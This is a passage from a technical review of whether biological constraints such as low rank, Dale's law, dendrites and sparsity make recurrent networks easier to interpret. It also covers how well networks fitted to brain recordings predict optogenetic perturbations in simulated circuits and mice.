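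A network could have the weight matrix [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and a first unit that is always silent during the task. The largest mode, with a singular value of 10, would then have no effect. Truncating the matrix to rank one would keep that mode and delete the only connection in use, whereas the operative method would keep the smaller mode.

With this method, a rank-15 matrix was enough for the first task and a rank-29 matrix for the second. The trained networks had high-rank wiring but could work at far lower rank, as long as the researchers kept the right part of the wiring. Hawes and Nolan's figure of 224 may overstate how many directions their agent needs, because they also ranked modes by singular value.

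However, operative dimensions are reliable only near the sampled states. When Krause and colleagues derived them from trials in one context, the reduced network performed poorly in the other. Dimensions derived at the training speeds could also omit the corrections that Hawes and Nolan's agent needs at half speed. A good test would be to derive the dimensions at the training speeds and measure performance at new ones.

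Truncating the whole matrix also removes most of the random weights from which training started. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020), Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues found that unconstrained training on several neuroscience tasks changed the recurrent weights by an approximately low-rank matrix. The final weights can still have high rank because they include the random starting weights. If the same is true for path integration, some of the high-rank wiring may matter only because training adapted to whatever random connections were there. Keeping the starting weights and truncating only the learned change would test this.

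### Whether the two results conflict

Hawes and Nolan show that their agent relies on high-rank wiring, but not that path integration requires it. A rank-one network can track position exactly. Suppose a network has N ReLU units, every recurrent weight is 1/N, and each unit receives the current speed with an input weight of 1. At each step, every unit's input is the average of all the units' previous activities plus the current speed. If all the units start at zero, each one's activity equals the total distance travelled, whether or not the speeds are familiar.

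Training may still have trouble finding or keeping that solution. If the recurrent weights were 1 per cent too large, the stored distance would grow by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 steps, even if the agent stood still. Many weak corrections may be easier to learn than one precisely tuned loop. A network trained at rank five might fail for this reason, or it might find an accurate solution that truncation cannot reveal, because the remaining weights are not retrained after truncation.

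The two studies also changed the test conditions in different ways. One blurred or darkened the frames, a disturbance that a game-playing network should ignore, while the other lowered the speed, which is information the navigator has to use. Wiring that passes on fewer directions of activity could help with the first change and hurt with the second, so both results could hold even if the two studies had limited rank in the same way.

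A decisive experiment would train networks at several ranks on the same task, with both kinds of change at test time. It would need these comparisons:

- Full-rank networks that also store their weights as a product of two matrices, to separate the effect of rank from the effect of that form of storage.
- Sparse and smaller dense networks with the same number of parameters.
- Full-rank networks with equally weak starting recurrence, and a separately tuned learning rate for every design.
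- Truncated networks that then receive more training at the reduced rank.

Each design would need many random starts, with failed runs included, because about half of Hawes and Nolan's networks did not learn the task. The researchers would then compare networks with equal accuracy under the training conditions. If networks trained at rank five performed as well at half speed as full-rank ones, the high-rank corrections would be just one possible solution that unconstrained training finds. If the rank-five networks consistently failed at half speed, even after careful tuning, that would be much stronger evidence that limiting rank harms generalisation on this task.

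## Looking inside trained networks: are they easier to interpret?

The evidence for the common claim that biological constraints make networks easier to interpret depends on what researchers mean by "interpret". Limiting the rank of the recurrent weights makes a network's dynamics much easier to describe, but dendritic wiring made individual units less specific to one class. In one network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, sparsity may explain much of the modular wiring. Researchers who altered the activity inside trained dendritic networks found that networks with the same wiring plan can use that plan very differently.

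### Which units respond to which classes

Chavlis and Poirazi measured how selective units were in networks trained on Fashion MNIST. They counted a unit as responding to a class if its output was above zero for more than 400 of that class's roughly 1,000 test images. They also calculated each unit's entropy, which is 0 if the unit is active for only one class and about 3.3 bits if it is equally active for all ten.

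Most units in the dense network were class-specific. In dendritic networks with random, local or global sampling, most units in both layers had mixed selectivity. The dendritic networks were slightly more accurate, but their units were harder to interpret, at least by this measure. Chavlis and Poirazi suggest that mixed selectivity is a different learning strategy and may help explain why dendritic networks overfit less, but so far the evidence for this link is only correlational.

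Another, simpler explanation is that each dendrite in these networks receives only 16 pixels. A 4-by-4 patch of sleeve looks much the same in a pullover, a coat and a shirt, so a unit that receives only this patch can hardly respond to just one of them. Even a soma with eight dendrites draws on at most 128 pixels, while a dense unit receives all 784. The analysis left out dendritic networks with full sampling, so it does not separate the effect of the limited input from the effect of the branches.

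The class count also doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit that outputs 5 for boots and 0.1 for everything else would count as responding to all ten classes. A unit can also be easy to interpret without being class-specific. For example, a dendrite that detects a vertical edge is easy to describe, even though many kinds of clothing have vertical edges.

Dendritic units can be easy to interpret when the designer gives each one a role. Safaai and colleagues built a ten-neuron MNIST classifier in which each neuron's output was the score for one digit. After training, a neuron's excitatory contacts tended to fall on pixels that are active in its own digit. Its inhibitory contacts fell on fewer of these pixels, and some acted strongly on pixels that are dark in its digit but bright in others. An analyst can read these contacts as evidence for and against the digit. However, this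 clarity comes largely from assigning one output to each neuron. An ordinary linear classifier was more accurate, and its weights are just as easy to map onto the image.

### When non-negative activity separates factors

Another biological constraint should make units more selective. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington and colleagues consider networks whose activity cannot be negative and costs energy. Suppose a network has to represent two independent quantities, e₁ and e₂, which each vary evenly between −1 and 1. It could give each quantity its own unit,

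z₁ = e₁ + 1 and z₂ = e₂ + 1,

or mix them,

z₁ = 0.71(e₁ + e₂) + 1.41 and z₂ = 0.71(e₁ − e₂) + 1.41.

The selective and mixed versions carry the same information, and their units vary by the same amount. Each unit's constant is the smallest that keeps its activity from going below zero. A mixed unit needs a larger constant because both of its terms can reach their lowest values together. If energy use is the average squared activity, a selective unit uses 1.33 and a mixed unit uses 2.33.

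Whittington and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting like this one, each unit in the most efficient non-negative representation responds to at most one factor. In their simulations, non-negativity and efficiency also separate factors in more complex multilayer networks.

The argument depends on e₁ and e₂ sometimes being extreme at the same time. If e₁² + e₂² never exceeded 1, a constant of 1 would be enough for the mixed units too, and they would be at least as efficient as the selective ones.

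The theory does not conflict with the dendritic results, because Chavlis and Poirazi's units can have negative outputs and clothing classes are not independent factors (each image belongs to only one). It also doesn't predict readable units in every E/I network. For example, EISep's units have non-negative activity, but its training includes no energy cost.

### Two groups that inhibit each other

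The best-known evidence for modular wiring under Dale's law comes from a task in which EISep chooses the stronger of two noisy signals. Wang and colleagues sorted the trained units by d′, the difference between a unit's average activity when signal 1 is stronger and when signal 2 is stronger, divided by the typical spread of its activity. Units with d′ above 0.1 formed one group and units below −0.1 formed another. These thresholds are low. A unit that averages 1.2 on one kind of trial and 1.0 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, has a d′ of 0.2 and joins a group, even though its activity on a single trial is a poor predictor of which signal is stronger.

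The weights within each group were mainly excitatory, and the weights between the groups were mainly inhibitory. This is a winner-take-all circuit, in which each group strengthens itself and suppresses the other until one dominates. Neuroscientists often use this circuit to model perceptual decisions. An ordinary RNN trained on the task had no clear difference between the weights within and between groups.

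An EISep unit cannot excite its own group and inhibit the other, because all its outgoing weights have the same sign. The pattern therefore requires excitatory units to connect mainly within their own group and inhibitory units to connect mainly to the other group. A unit in an ordinary RNN can excite some units and inhibit others, so that network could also have formed the same circuit, but it did not do so during training.

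This is a single case study based on the pattern of the weights. If the circuit works as it appears to, removing inhibition between the groups should impair choices more than removing the same amount elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point out that EISep makes such targeted lesions possible.

They also measured modularity in the networks that learned 20 tasks. Their score can be written as

Q = (share of excitation within groups − share expected by chance) − (share of inhibition within groups − share expected by chance).

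Q is (1 − 0.5) − (0 − 0.5) = 1 for two equal groups with all the excitation inside them and all the inhibition between them. EISep had the highest average Q with both clustering methods that Wang and colleagues used to find groups.

Sparsity may account for part of this lead. For each network, the researchers tried between 2 and 10 groups, with several random restarts, and kept the grouping with the highest score. Such a search can find apparent groups even in random wiring, especially when connections are few. To test how much sparsity contributes, one could shuffle each EISep unit's weights among its targets and repeat the search, and also score an ordinary RNN trained to be equally sparse.

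Much of EISep's sparsity is present before training. Wang and colleagues count a weight as negligible if it is smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights' magnitudes. Based on the starting distributions, about 52 per cent of EISep's initial weights are negligible, compared with about 5 per cent in an ordinary RNN. Setting the negligible weights of a trained network to zero barely changed its performance, so an analyst can ignore them.

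### Modules from short wiring

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, pursue modular wiring more directly with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give each unit a position in space and add a penalty to the loss for every connection, equal to its length times the size of its weight. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty if the connection has length 1, and 2 if it has length 4. Training keeps a long connection only if it reduces errors enough to outweigh its penalty. The method also swaps units during training to bring connected ones closer together. People can see modules with the naked eye in diagrams of the resulting networks.

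Much of this method is generic, though. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) breaks it down into "L1 + Local + Swap", where L1 is the standard penalty on the size of the weights, so the right control is a network trained with L1 alone and tuned to keep the same number of connections. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change what the network computes, so one could tidy the diagram of an ordinary sparse network the same way after training.

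### Small circuits from sparsity alone

Sparsity can make circuits much easier to read even when it isn't motivated by biology. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformer language models to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

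The researchers at OpenAI then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely impaired the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

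The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens (short pieces of text) give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore cause errors, and they did, even in the complete model rather than just the isolated circuit. Correctly predicting this unexpected failure is much stronger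 evidence that they understood the circuit than a diagram would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The 16-fold difference is an average over all the tasks, but the readable algorithms come from only three circuits, which Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple. For a model of a given size, sparser weights produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

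Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the transformer's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it did not.

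Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.009, those places account for 10 per cent. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

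The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The models include one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. To pass in the last column, a weight needed a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
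|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two Drori models, and the rate in the sparse one is about six times as high as in the other. But more than 80 per cent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters, so an analyst would still have to work out what the weight does.

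Sparsity made the circuits in these transformers much smaller, even though the transformers have no excitatory or inhibitory units and their weights can take either sign. Sparsity is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the readable wiring in EISep.

### Describing activity with a few states

A network's activity may be easier to describe than its wiring. Wang and colleagues looked for simple structure in EISep's activity while it played Lunar Lander. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment to one of a few states, and separately used fixed rules to divide each flight into phases. They measured how closely the states matched the phases on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

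The match was much closer in EISep than in the ordinary RNN, for both the actor and the critic. But EISep also earned more reward in this game, and a network that flies badly may pass through the phases in a less orderly way. Comparing networks that earn similar rewards would show whether EISep's activity is easier to interpret even when performance is equal. Wang and colleagues also show smooth activity in EISep and repetitive jitter in the ordinary network, but these plots are only illustrations from individual episodes.

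### Drawing the dynamics of a low-rank network

Low-rank networks allow a more complete description. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-two RNN to remember two bits. Pulses of +1 or −1 on two input channels set the bits, and the network had to hold them until the next pulse. The network's two latent variables define a plane, and the researchers found four stable fixed points on it, one for each combination of bits. Input to the first channel removed two of them.

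The one-bit memory from the section on mathematics shows how an input can do this. In the type of RNN used here, an input u changes its equation to

dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ + u).

Without input, κ is stable at about 1.92 and −1.92. With u = 1, the right-hand side is at least 0.46 for every negative κ, so the negative state disappears and κ rises to about 1.99. When the input ends, κ settles at 1.92, so the memory has changed. In a two-bit memory, removing one value of one bit removes two of the four combinations.

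The published example is a single representative network, but the method applies to any RNN of this type with rank two. An analyst can also find the fixed points of a full-rank network, but the plane of a rank-two network also shows how the activity moves everywhere else, including how far a disturbance can push it before the memory changes.

### Watching a solution form

The same kind of plot can also show how a network learns. In their work on the ghost mechanism, Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-two RNN to receive one of two cues, wait, and then report which cue it was. The loss fell suddenly twice during training. At the first drop, two stable states appeared, one for each answer, so the network could distinguish the cues but answered too early. At the second, a slow region appeared on the path for each cue and delayed the answer. In these regions, called "ghosts", the activity almost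 stops but eventually moves on, as in the equation for the delayed switch. Further training adjusted the length of the delay.

The plots also showed that performance can jump suddenly during learning without a new stable state appearing. In a rank-one network that learned the delayed switch, Dinc and colleagues found exactly one fixed point after every pass through the training data. The jump came from a ghost that formed and gradually slowed the activity.

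In full-rank networks, the researchers had to search for slow points numerically, starting from states that the network had visited. They found ghosts there too, but the solutions differed from those in the low-rank networks. On the cue task, a full-rank network used a ghost to delay one answer and a curved path through its activity space to delay the other. Studying only the rank-two network would not have revealed the curved path, so a low-rank network that is easy to understand can still be an incomplete guide to how unconstrained networks solve the same task.

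The detailed accounts of the cue task come from representative networks, but Dinc and colleagues also tested a prediction of the theory. If confidently wrong outputs stall training, making the output less confident should restore the gradient. They designed an output with adjustable confidence, and full-rank networks that had stopped learning were able to start again when they used it.

Low rank makes it easier to work out an RNN's mechanism and makes the analysis more complete, but RNNs with no biological constraints can also be analysed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary RNNs with 50 to 200 units to produce random sequences with particular statistics. Without input, the activity settled at a single fixed point. With random input, it moved around closed loops and lingered in slow regions that corresponded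 to different outputs. A small set of "kick neurons" started the transitions between these regions, as interventions confirmed. The networks' trainable weight matrices were full-rank, with no constraints on the weights' signs, yet training gave them highly structured wiring.

### Silencing signals in dendritic trees

The wiring shows which signals reach a neuron, but not how much the network depends on them. Safaai and colleagues tested this dependence in DendriNet populations trained on CIFAR-10. Each neuron had a [3,3,3,3] tree, whose outermost level contains 81 of the 120 compartments and about two thirds of the contacts. The researchers replaced each outermost branch's output with its average over the training images, which preserves the branch's usual contribution but removes anything specific to the current image.

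Accuracy fell by 26.1 percentage points in the shunting networks and by only 1.2 points in the additive ones, although both had the same trees, the same number of contacts and similar accuracy beforehand. These are averages over 20 trained networks of each kind, with narrow margins of error. About two thirds of the contacts in the additive networks added almost nothing useful to the classifier beyond what the inner branches already provided.

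Safaai and colleagues also measured how much a small change in one branch's output alters the soma's output. A change in an outermost branch passes through four stages, and their effects multiply. If each stage passes on half of the change, the soma receives 1/16 of it, and if each passes on a fifth, the soma receives 1/625. In the trained networks, the effect shrank with distance from the soma under both rules, but much more steeply under the additive rule.

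The result shows what these trained networks rely on, but it doesn't establish that each design requires it. Replacing a signal can also put a network into a state that never occurred in training, which may exaggerate the damage.

Removing all inhibition can hide such differences. In five-layer networks with separate inhibitory units, it reduced accuracy to near chance under both rules. The researchers then replaced one layer's inhibition with the inhibition that another image of the same class had produced. This harmed shunting networks most near the input, while additive networks were more sensitive near the output. The two kinds of network therefore used image-specific inhibition at different depths.

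### Swapping inhibitory signals

A fall in accuracy shows that a signal matters, but not what it does. Safaai and colleagues tested the role of inhibition more precisely with the Extended MNIST task in which a cue shifts the correct answer. They presented a character with one cue but gave the second layer the inhibition that the next cue would have produced. If inhibition selects the answer, a network shown character 7 with cue 0 should answer 8 instead of 7.

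The separately tuned additive network gave the other cue's answer on 15.0 per cent of trials. The main shunting network, which was more accurate on the task, did so on 1.4 per cent, less than the 2.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 47 characters. This test, like the activity clamp in the trained navigator, checks for a particular change in behaviour predicted in advance, so it is better evidence of a signal's role than a loss of accuracy.

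The integration rule alone does not explain the difference. A shunting network with another activation function followed the swapped inhibition much more often than the main shunting network did, while an additive network trained with the shunting network's settings rarely followed it. All these networks had inhibitory units in the same places. In the main shunting network, the researchers could also read the cue from the activity of the first layer's excitatory units, so cue information had another route to the answer.

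Finding an inhibitory pathway in a network therefore does not show how much the network relies on it. This limits how much Dale's law can help with interpretability. Separate excitatory and inhibitory units give an analyst clear targets for an intervention, unlike units with mixed signs. But the analyst still has to intervene to find out whether an inhibitory signal selects the answer or barely affects the choice.

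### Testing whether people understand

None of these studies tested whether people understand constrained networks better than ordinary ones. The evidence consists of numerical scores, descriptions written by a language model, and explanations by the researchers who trained the networks. Gao and colleagues come closest to measuring human effort. They spent about one researcher-day on each of their three circuits, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long a similar circuit in a dense model would take.

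In a direct test, analysts would study constrained and ordinary networks of equal accuracy and sparsity for a fixed time each, then predict how each network responds to unfamiliar inputs and to the removal of particular units or connections. The accuracy of their predictions would show whether a constraint had helped them understand the network or had only made it look orderly. For instance, an analyst who assumed that every branch of an additive dendritic tree mattered would wrongly predict that silencing the outermost branches would greatly reduce performance.

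## Networks fitted to brain data and tested on unseen interventions

A network trained on a task can solve it in any way that works, so an explanation of its wiring only has to be true of that network. By contrast, neuroscientists who fit a network to brain recordings usually match its units to recorded neurons, train it to reproduce the recorded activity, and treat the result as a hypothesis about the animal's circuit. That hypothesis can be wrong even if the network reproduces every recording. The most demanding test is to disturb the animal's circuit in a way absent from the training data and compare the circuit's response with the network's prediction.

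### Why a good fit can be wrong

Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are both active on half of all trials and both silent on the rest. In one possible circuit, outside input activates A on 50 per cent of trials, and A then activates B. In another, each area receives its own independent input on about 29 per cent of trials, and each activates the other. Both areas then stay silent only if both inputs are absent, which has a probability of 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

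In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues judge fitted networks by their response to interventions. They explain why with an example of two circuits, each containing A and B, that produce identical activity and so cannot be told apart by passive recording. Silencing B leaves A active on 50 per cent of trials in the first circuit but reduces this to 29 per cent in the second.

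### Predicting the effect of light in simulated circuits

Sourmpis and colleagues simulated two circuits that pose the same problem more realistically. Each had 500 spiking neurons, 80 per cent of them excitatory, in two areas, A and B. One circuit was feedforward, with no connections from B back to A, and the other was recurrent. Both responded to a stimulus on about half of the trials, and those trials counted as hits. The researchers tuned the circuits until corresponding neurons had almost the same average activity.

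They then fitted RNNs to 1,000 trials from each circuit. The unconstrained RNN had units with ordinary S-shaped activation functions, and any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The constrained one, called bioRNN, had spiking units and obeyed Dale's law. Its inhibitory units connected only within their own area, as inhibitory neurons in the cortex mostly do, and a penalty discouraged connections between areas. They gave both RNNs one unit for each neuron and trained them on the same data for the same number of steps.

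Optogenetics lets experimenters switch chosen cells on or off with light, after making those cells produce light-sensitive channels. To silence an area of cortex, they usually activate its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. Sourmpis and colleagues imitated this by injecting current into the inhibitory units of area B. In other trials, they activated the area by injecting current into its excitatory units. The RNNs had not been trained on either kind of trial.

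Although the unconstrained RNNs fitted the undisturbed trials slightly better than the bioRNNs, they mispredicted the change in hit rate by 48.5 percentage points on average, and the bioRNNs by 7. When the simulated light silenced B, every trial in the unconstrained RNNs became a hit, while the hit rate in the circuits they were supposed to copy changed by 3 points or not at all.

### Which constraints mattered

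Sourmpis and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time to find out which ones helped. The table shows how far each network's activity in area A was from that of the circuit it copied, so lower numbers are better. To calculate this distance, they matched generated trials with recorded ones to minimize the total squared difference.

| Network | Feedforward circuit, no light | Feedforward circuit, light | Recurrent circuit, no light | Recurrent circuit, light |
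|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioRNN | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without spiking | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| With inhibition between areas | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Unconstrained RNN | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |

The distances without light are all similar and don't predict the differences that appear with light. Removing Dale's law or allowing inhibition between areas worsened the results most consistently. Spiking made no significant difference. The sparsity penalty did not reliably help, and its effect depended on the circuit. It pushes connections from B to A towards zero, which is right for the feedforward circuit but not for the recurrent one. Many of the distances with light are uncertain. For example, the 95 per cent interval around 1.37 is more than 1.37 wide.

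Another variant kept all the biological constraints but left out the part of the training loss that matches individual trials. It fitted undisturbed trials worse than any other network, with distances of 0.33 and 0.35, but predicted activity under light much better than the unconstrained RNN, with a distance of 0.44 in both circuits.

Sourmpis and colleagues explain the result by noting that the light acts on one type of cell, and that Dale's law and local inhibition guarantee those cells have the right kind of direct effect on their targets. Recordings of undisturbed activity often can't reveal that effect. Suppose an excitatory neuron and an inhibitory one always fire at the same rate, and connect to a third neuron with weights of 0.7 and −0.2. The third neuron receives 0.5 times their common rate, so weights of 0.1 and 0.4 would fit equally well. If light raises only the inhibitory neuron's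 rate by 1, the true input falls by 0.2, but the fitted network predicts a rise of 0.4. Dale's law rules out that solution because the inhibitory neuron's weight must be negative. It still allows weights of 1.5 and −1, which correctly predict a fall, but one five times too large.

The explanation also makes it less likely that Dale's law helped only by providing better starting weights, as it might in task training. Sourmpis and colleagues removed the law by omitting the step that resets wrong-sign weights to zero, so the network without it could still start from the same kind of weights. The law helped by preventing weights from taking the wrong sign during fitting.

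But the simulated test favoured the bioRNN, because the circuits it had to copy were also spiking networks that obeyed Dale's law and had only local inhibition. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the simulated light until it had an effect in the bioRNN. The experiment shows that correct assumptions about cell types greatly improve predictions, but not whether the same assumptions are accurate enough for a real cortex.

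### The same test in mice

Sourmpis and colleagues used published recordings from 18 mice. Each mouse had to notice a deflection of its whisker, wait one second for a tone, and then lick a spout for water. The researchers modelled six cortical areas with 250 neurons each. No experiment had recorded all 1,500 neurons together, so they combined neurons from different sessions. The fitted networks also produced a jaw movement, which a separate classifier labelled as a lick or not.

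The original experiments used light to silence one area at a time during the whisker stimulus, the delay or the response. The bioRNN's predictions of the change in lick rate were wrong by 16 percentage points on average, and the unconstrained RNN's by 21. Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement, spiking helped slightly, and sparsity did not help. The unconstrained RNN again fit undisturbed trials better on average, with a distance of 0.62 compared with 0.76 for the bioRNN.

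A five-point gain is much less impressive than the gain in the simulation, and the mouse data limit what one can conclude from it. The experimenters recorded only behaviour during these light trials, so nobody could check the predicted neural activity. A network can predict the correct lick rate for the wrong reason, just as it can when fitting undisturbed activity. Sourmpis and colleagues also used the perturbation data, though not for training, to choose the light strength that gave their model the best match to the recorded lick rates.

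The statistical test compared only three to six random starts of each design, so it measures how much the result depends on the starting weights and gives little information about how it would vary across mice or tasks. The bioRNN was accurate for three areas, including the one that first receives whisker signals and the one that controls the tongue and jaw, but it underestimated the effect of silencing the other three. An error of 16 points would be easier to judge if compared with the error of a model that always predicts no change.

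A reviewer of an earlier version of *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* suggested that training on some light trials might improve predictions for others and reduce the need for the biological constraints. Sourmpis and colleagues do not rule out that larger datasets or low-rank wiring could bring similar gains.

They also propose using networks that pass such tests to find which neurons most influence jaw movement at a given moment, by computing the gradient of the movement with respect to each neuron's input. In simulations, stimulating the 20 neurons with the highest gradients for a tenth of a second increased the movement, and stimulating those with the lowest gradients reduced it. The simulations used a fitted network in place of the mouse, so they show that the method can find influential units in a network, but finding them in an animal also requires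 the fitted network to be accurate.

### Low-rank networks fitted to recordings

Constraining a fitted network to low rank reduces its recurrent activity to a few latent variables that an analyst can study, but it does not specify cell types. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) introduced LINT, a method that trains the two thin matrices of a low-rank network to reproduce recorded activity.

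They first tried it on artificial networks, where they could check the answer. One was a full-rank RNN that received two noisy signals and a cue for which to report. A rank-one network reproduced its activity accurately. Truncating the full-rank weights matched the activity about as well only at rank four or five, and some networks needed a much higher rank. This supports the earlier point that truncation can overstate how many directions a network needs.

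The fitted network also predicted the effect of an intervention. Valente and colleagues sorted its units by their weights and found two groups. Silencing either group impaired choices in one context but not the other. Silencing the same units in the original full-rank network had the same effect, although the groups were not visible in that network's own weights. This is good evidence that a low-rank fit can identify a real mechanism, at least when the analyst can record every unit.

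The same method gave simple descriptions of recordings from two monkeys performing a similar task. In conditions left out of the fitting, rank-one networks explained 66 per cent of the variance for one monkey and 57 per cent for the other, and higher ranks barely improved on this. But Valente and colleagues had averaged each neuron's activity over trials and kept only the 12 largest patterns, which removed much of what a higher-rank network might have captured. In the fitted networks, they could silence 570 of 727 neurons for one monkey and 389 of 574 for the other without much effect on the task. They did not test this prediction in the animals.

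Averaging over trials also discards the variation between them. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, keep that variation by adding noise to the latent variables. Their method simulates many possible paths of the latent variables, gives more weight to paths that match the recording, and adjusts the network to make the recording more probable.

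The network that Pals and colleagues fitted to one minute of electrical recordings from a human scalp needed three latent variables, while an earlier method without noise needed 16 to generate equally realistic data. They suggest that the brain signal has simple dynamics with random disturbances, which a network without noise can reproduce only with complicated dynamics. The number of latent variables therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions. An analyst who reports that a brain area "has" three dimensions should say what kind of noise the model allowed.

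They also fitted a rank-four network to spikes from the hippocampus of rats running along a track. The latent variables predicted a rat's position with an R² of 0.79 (where 1 is perfect), although position was not part of the training data. In another test, a rank-five network received the target of a monkey's reach as input and generated motor cortex activity. It produced plausible reaches for directions absent from the data, but without recordings for those directions, the researchers could not compare the generated activity with the monkey's.

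Low rank makes it easier to find every fixed point of such fitted networks. A network of 100 ReLU units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and silent units, and each could have a fixed point. If the network has rank two, its recurrent activity stays on a plane, and each unit's threshold is a line across that plane. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so a computer can check every one. Pals and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which guarantees that the search finds all the fixed points of the fitted network, though the brain may have different ones.

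### More recent low-rank methods

Two methods from 2026 address other weaknesses of these fits. One weakness is that fitting a separate network to each behaviour cannot show what the behaviours share. Jamkhandi and colleagues use a second network to generate the weights for each trial, and represent each trial by a short list of numbers. They averaged the lists for one type of input and used the average to predict activity under another. The low-rank version did much better than the full-rank one, for instance when using sine-wave trials to predict activity under a cosine wave. But the low-rank fits had the same rank as the network that generated the data, which favoured them. The method also recovered a ring of fixed points that earlier work had found in a network trained on a memory task.

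Another weakness is that latent variables have no natural axes. If κ₁ and κ₂ describe the activity, κ₁ + κ₂ and κ₁ − κ₂ describe it just as well. In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics and Connectivity*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose among these descriptions by penalising statistical dependence between groups of latent variables. They simulated 20 neurons driven by two independent systems with three variables each. All the methods they compared reconstructed the activity about equally well (R² of roughly 0.85), but their method recovered the two systems most accurately.

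That result shows how little we can learn about the latent variables from reconstruction accuracy. The penalty helped because the simulated systems were independent. If two processes in a brain constantly influence each other, the same penalty could hide their connection.

### Different circuits, same recordings

Different wiring can produce the same recordings. This is a more serious problem than the choice of axes, which only changes how the activity is described. When Valente and colleagues fitted low-rank networks to data from other low-rank networks, the fitted weights had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.57 with the true ones, even though the networks' activity matched closely. For the part of the wiring that affects undisturbed activity, the correlation was at least 0.93 on three of the four tasks and 0.63 on the fourth.

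The rest of the wiring can still matter under an intervention. For example, two networks of two tanh units, one with the weights [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and the other with [[1.5, 0.5], [1.5, 0.5]], both have rank one. When a network's two units are equally active, each receives twice that activity, so both networks behave like the one-bit memory described earlier and settle at about 1.92 or −1.92. If light silences the second unit, the first receives only its own feedback. With a feedback weight of 1.5, it holds the memory at about 1.29 or −1.29, but with a weight of 1, its activity gradually decays to zero. Such differences may average out when a large population is silenced, but they could make predictions about a few chosen cells wrong.

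Unrecorded neurons make the problem worse, as Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They studied two networks that add up an input over time, a line attractor and a feedforward chain, much like the two solutions to the memory task that Qian and Pehlevan analysed. They recorded 5 per cent of each network's neurons and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording. Both models matched the recorded activity very well, but both were line attractors, including the one fitted to the feedforward chain. In each model, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest.

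A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 4, neither excites itself, and both receive independent noise of equal strength. An experimenter records only neuron 2 and fits a linear model with one unit. According to the formula that Qian and colleagues derive for long recordings, the best-fitting unit excites itself with a weight of 16/18 ≈ 0.89, so its activity takes nine times as long to fade as it would without feedback. Neuron 2's activity changes slowly because of its input from neuron 1, but the model lacks that input and can reproduce the slowness only through feedback.

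A model with five latent variables has too few stages to copy a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through self-sustaining patterns. Analysts often strengthen this bias toward self-sustaining patterns by choosing the smallest number of latent variables that fits the data. In this case, preferring simple, readable models leads to the wrong mechanism.

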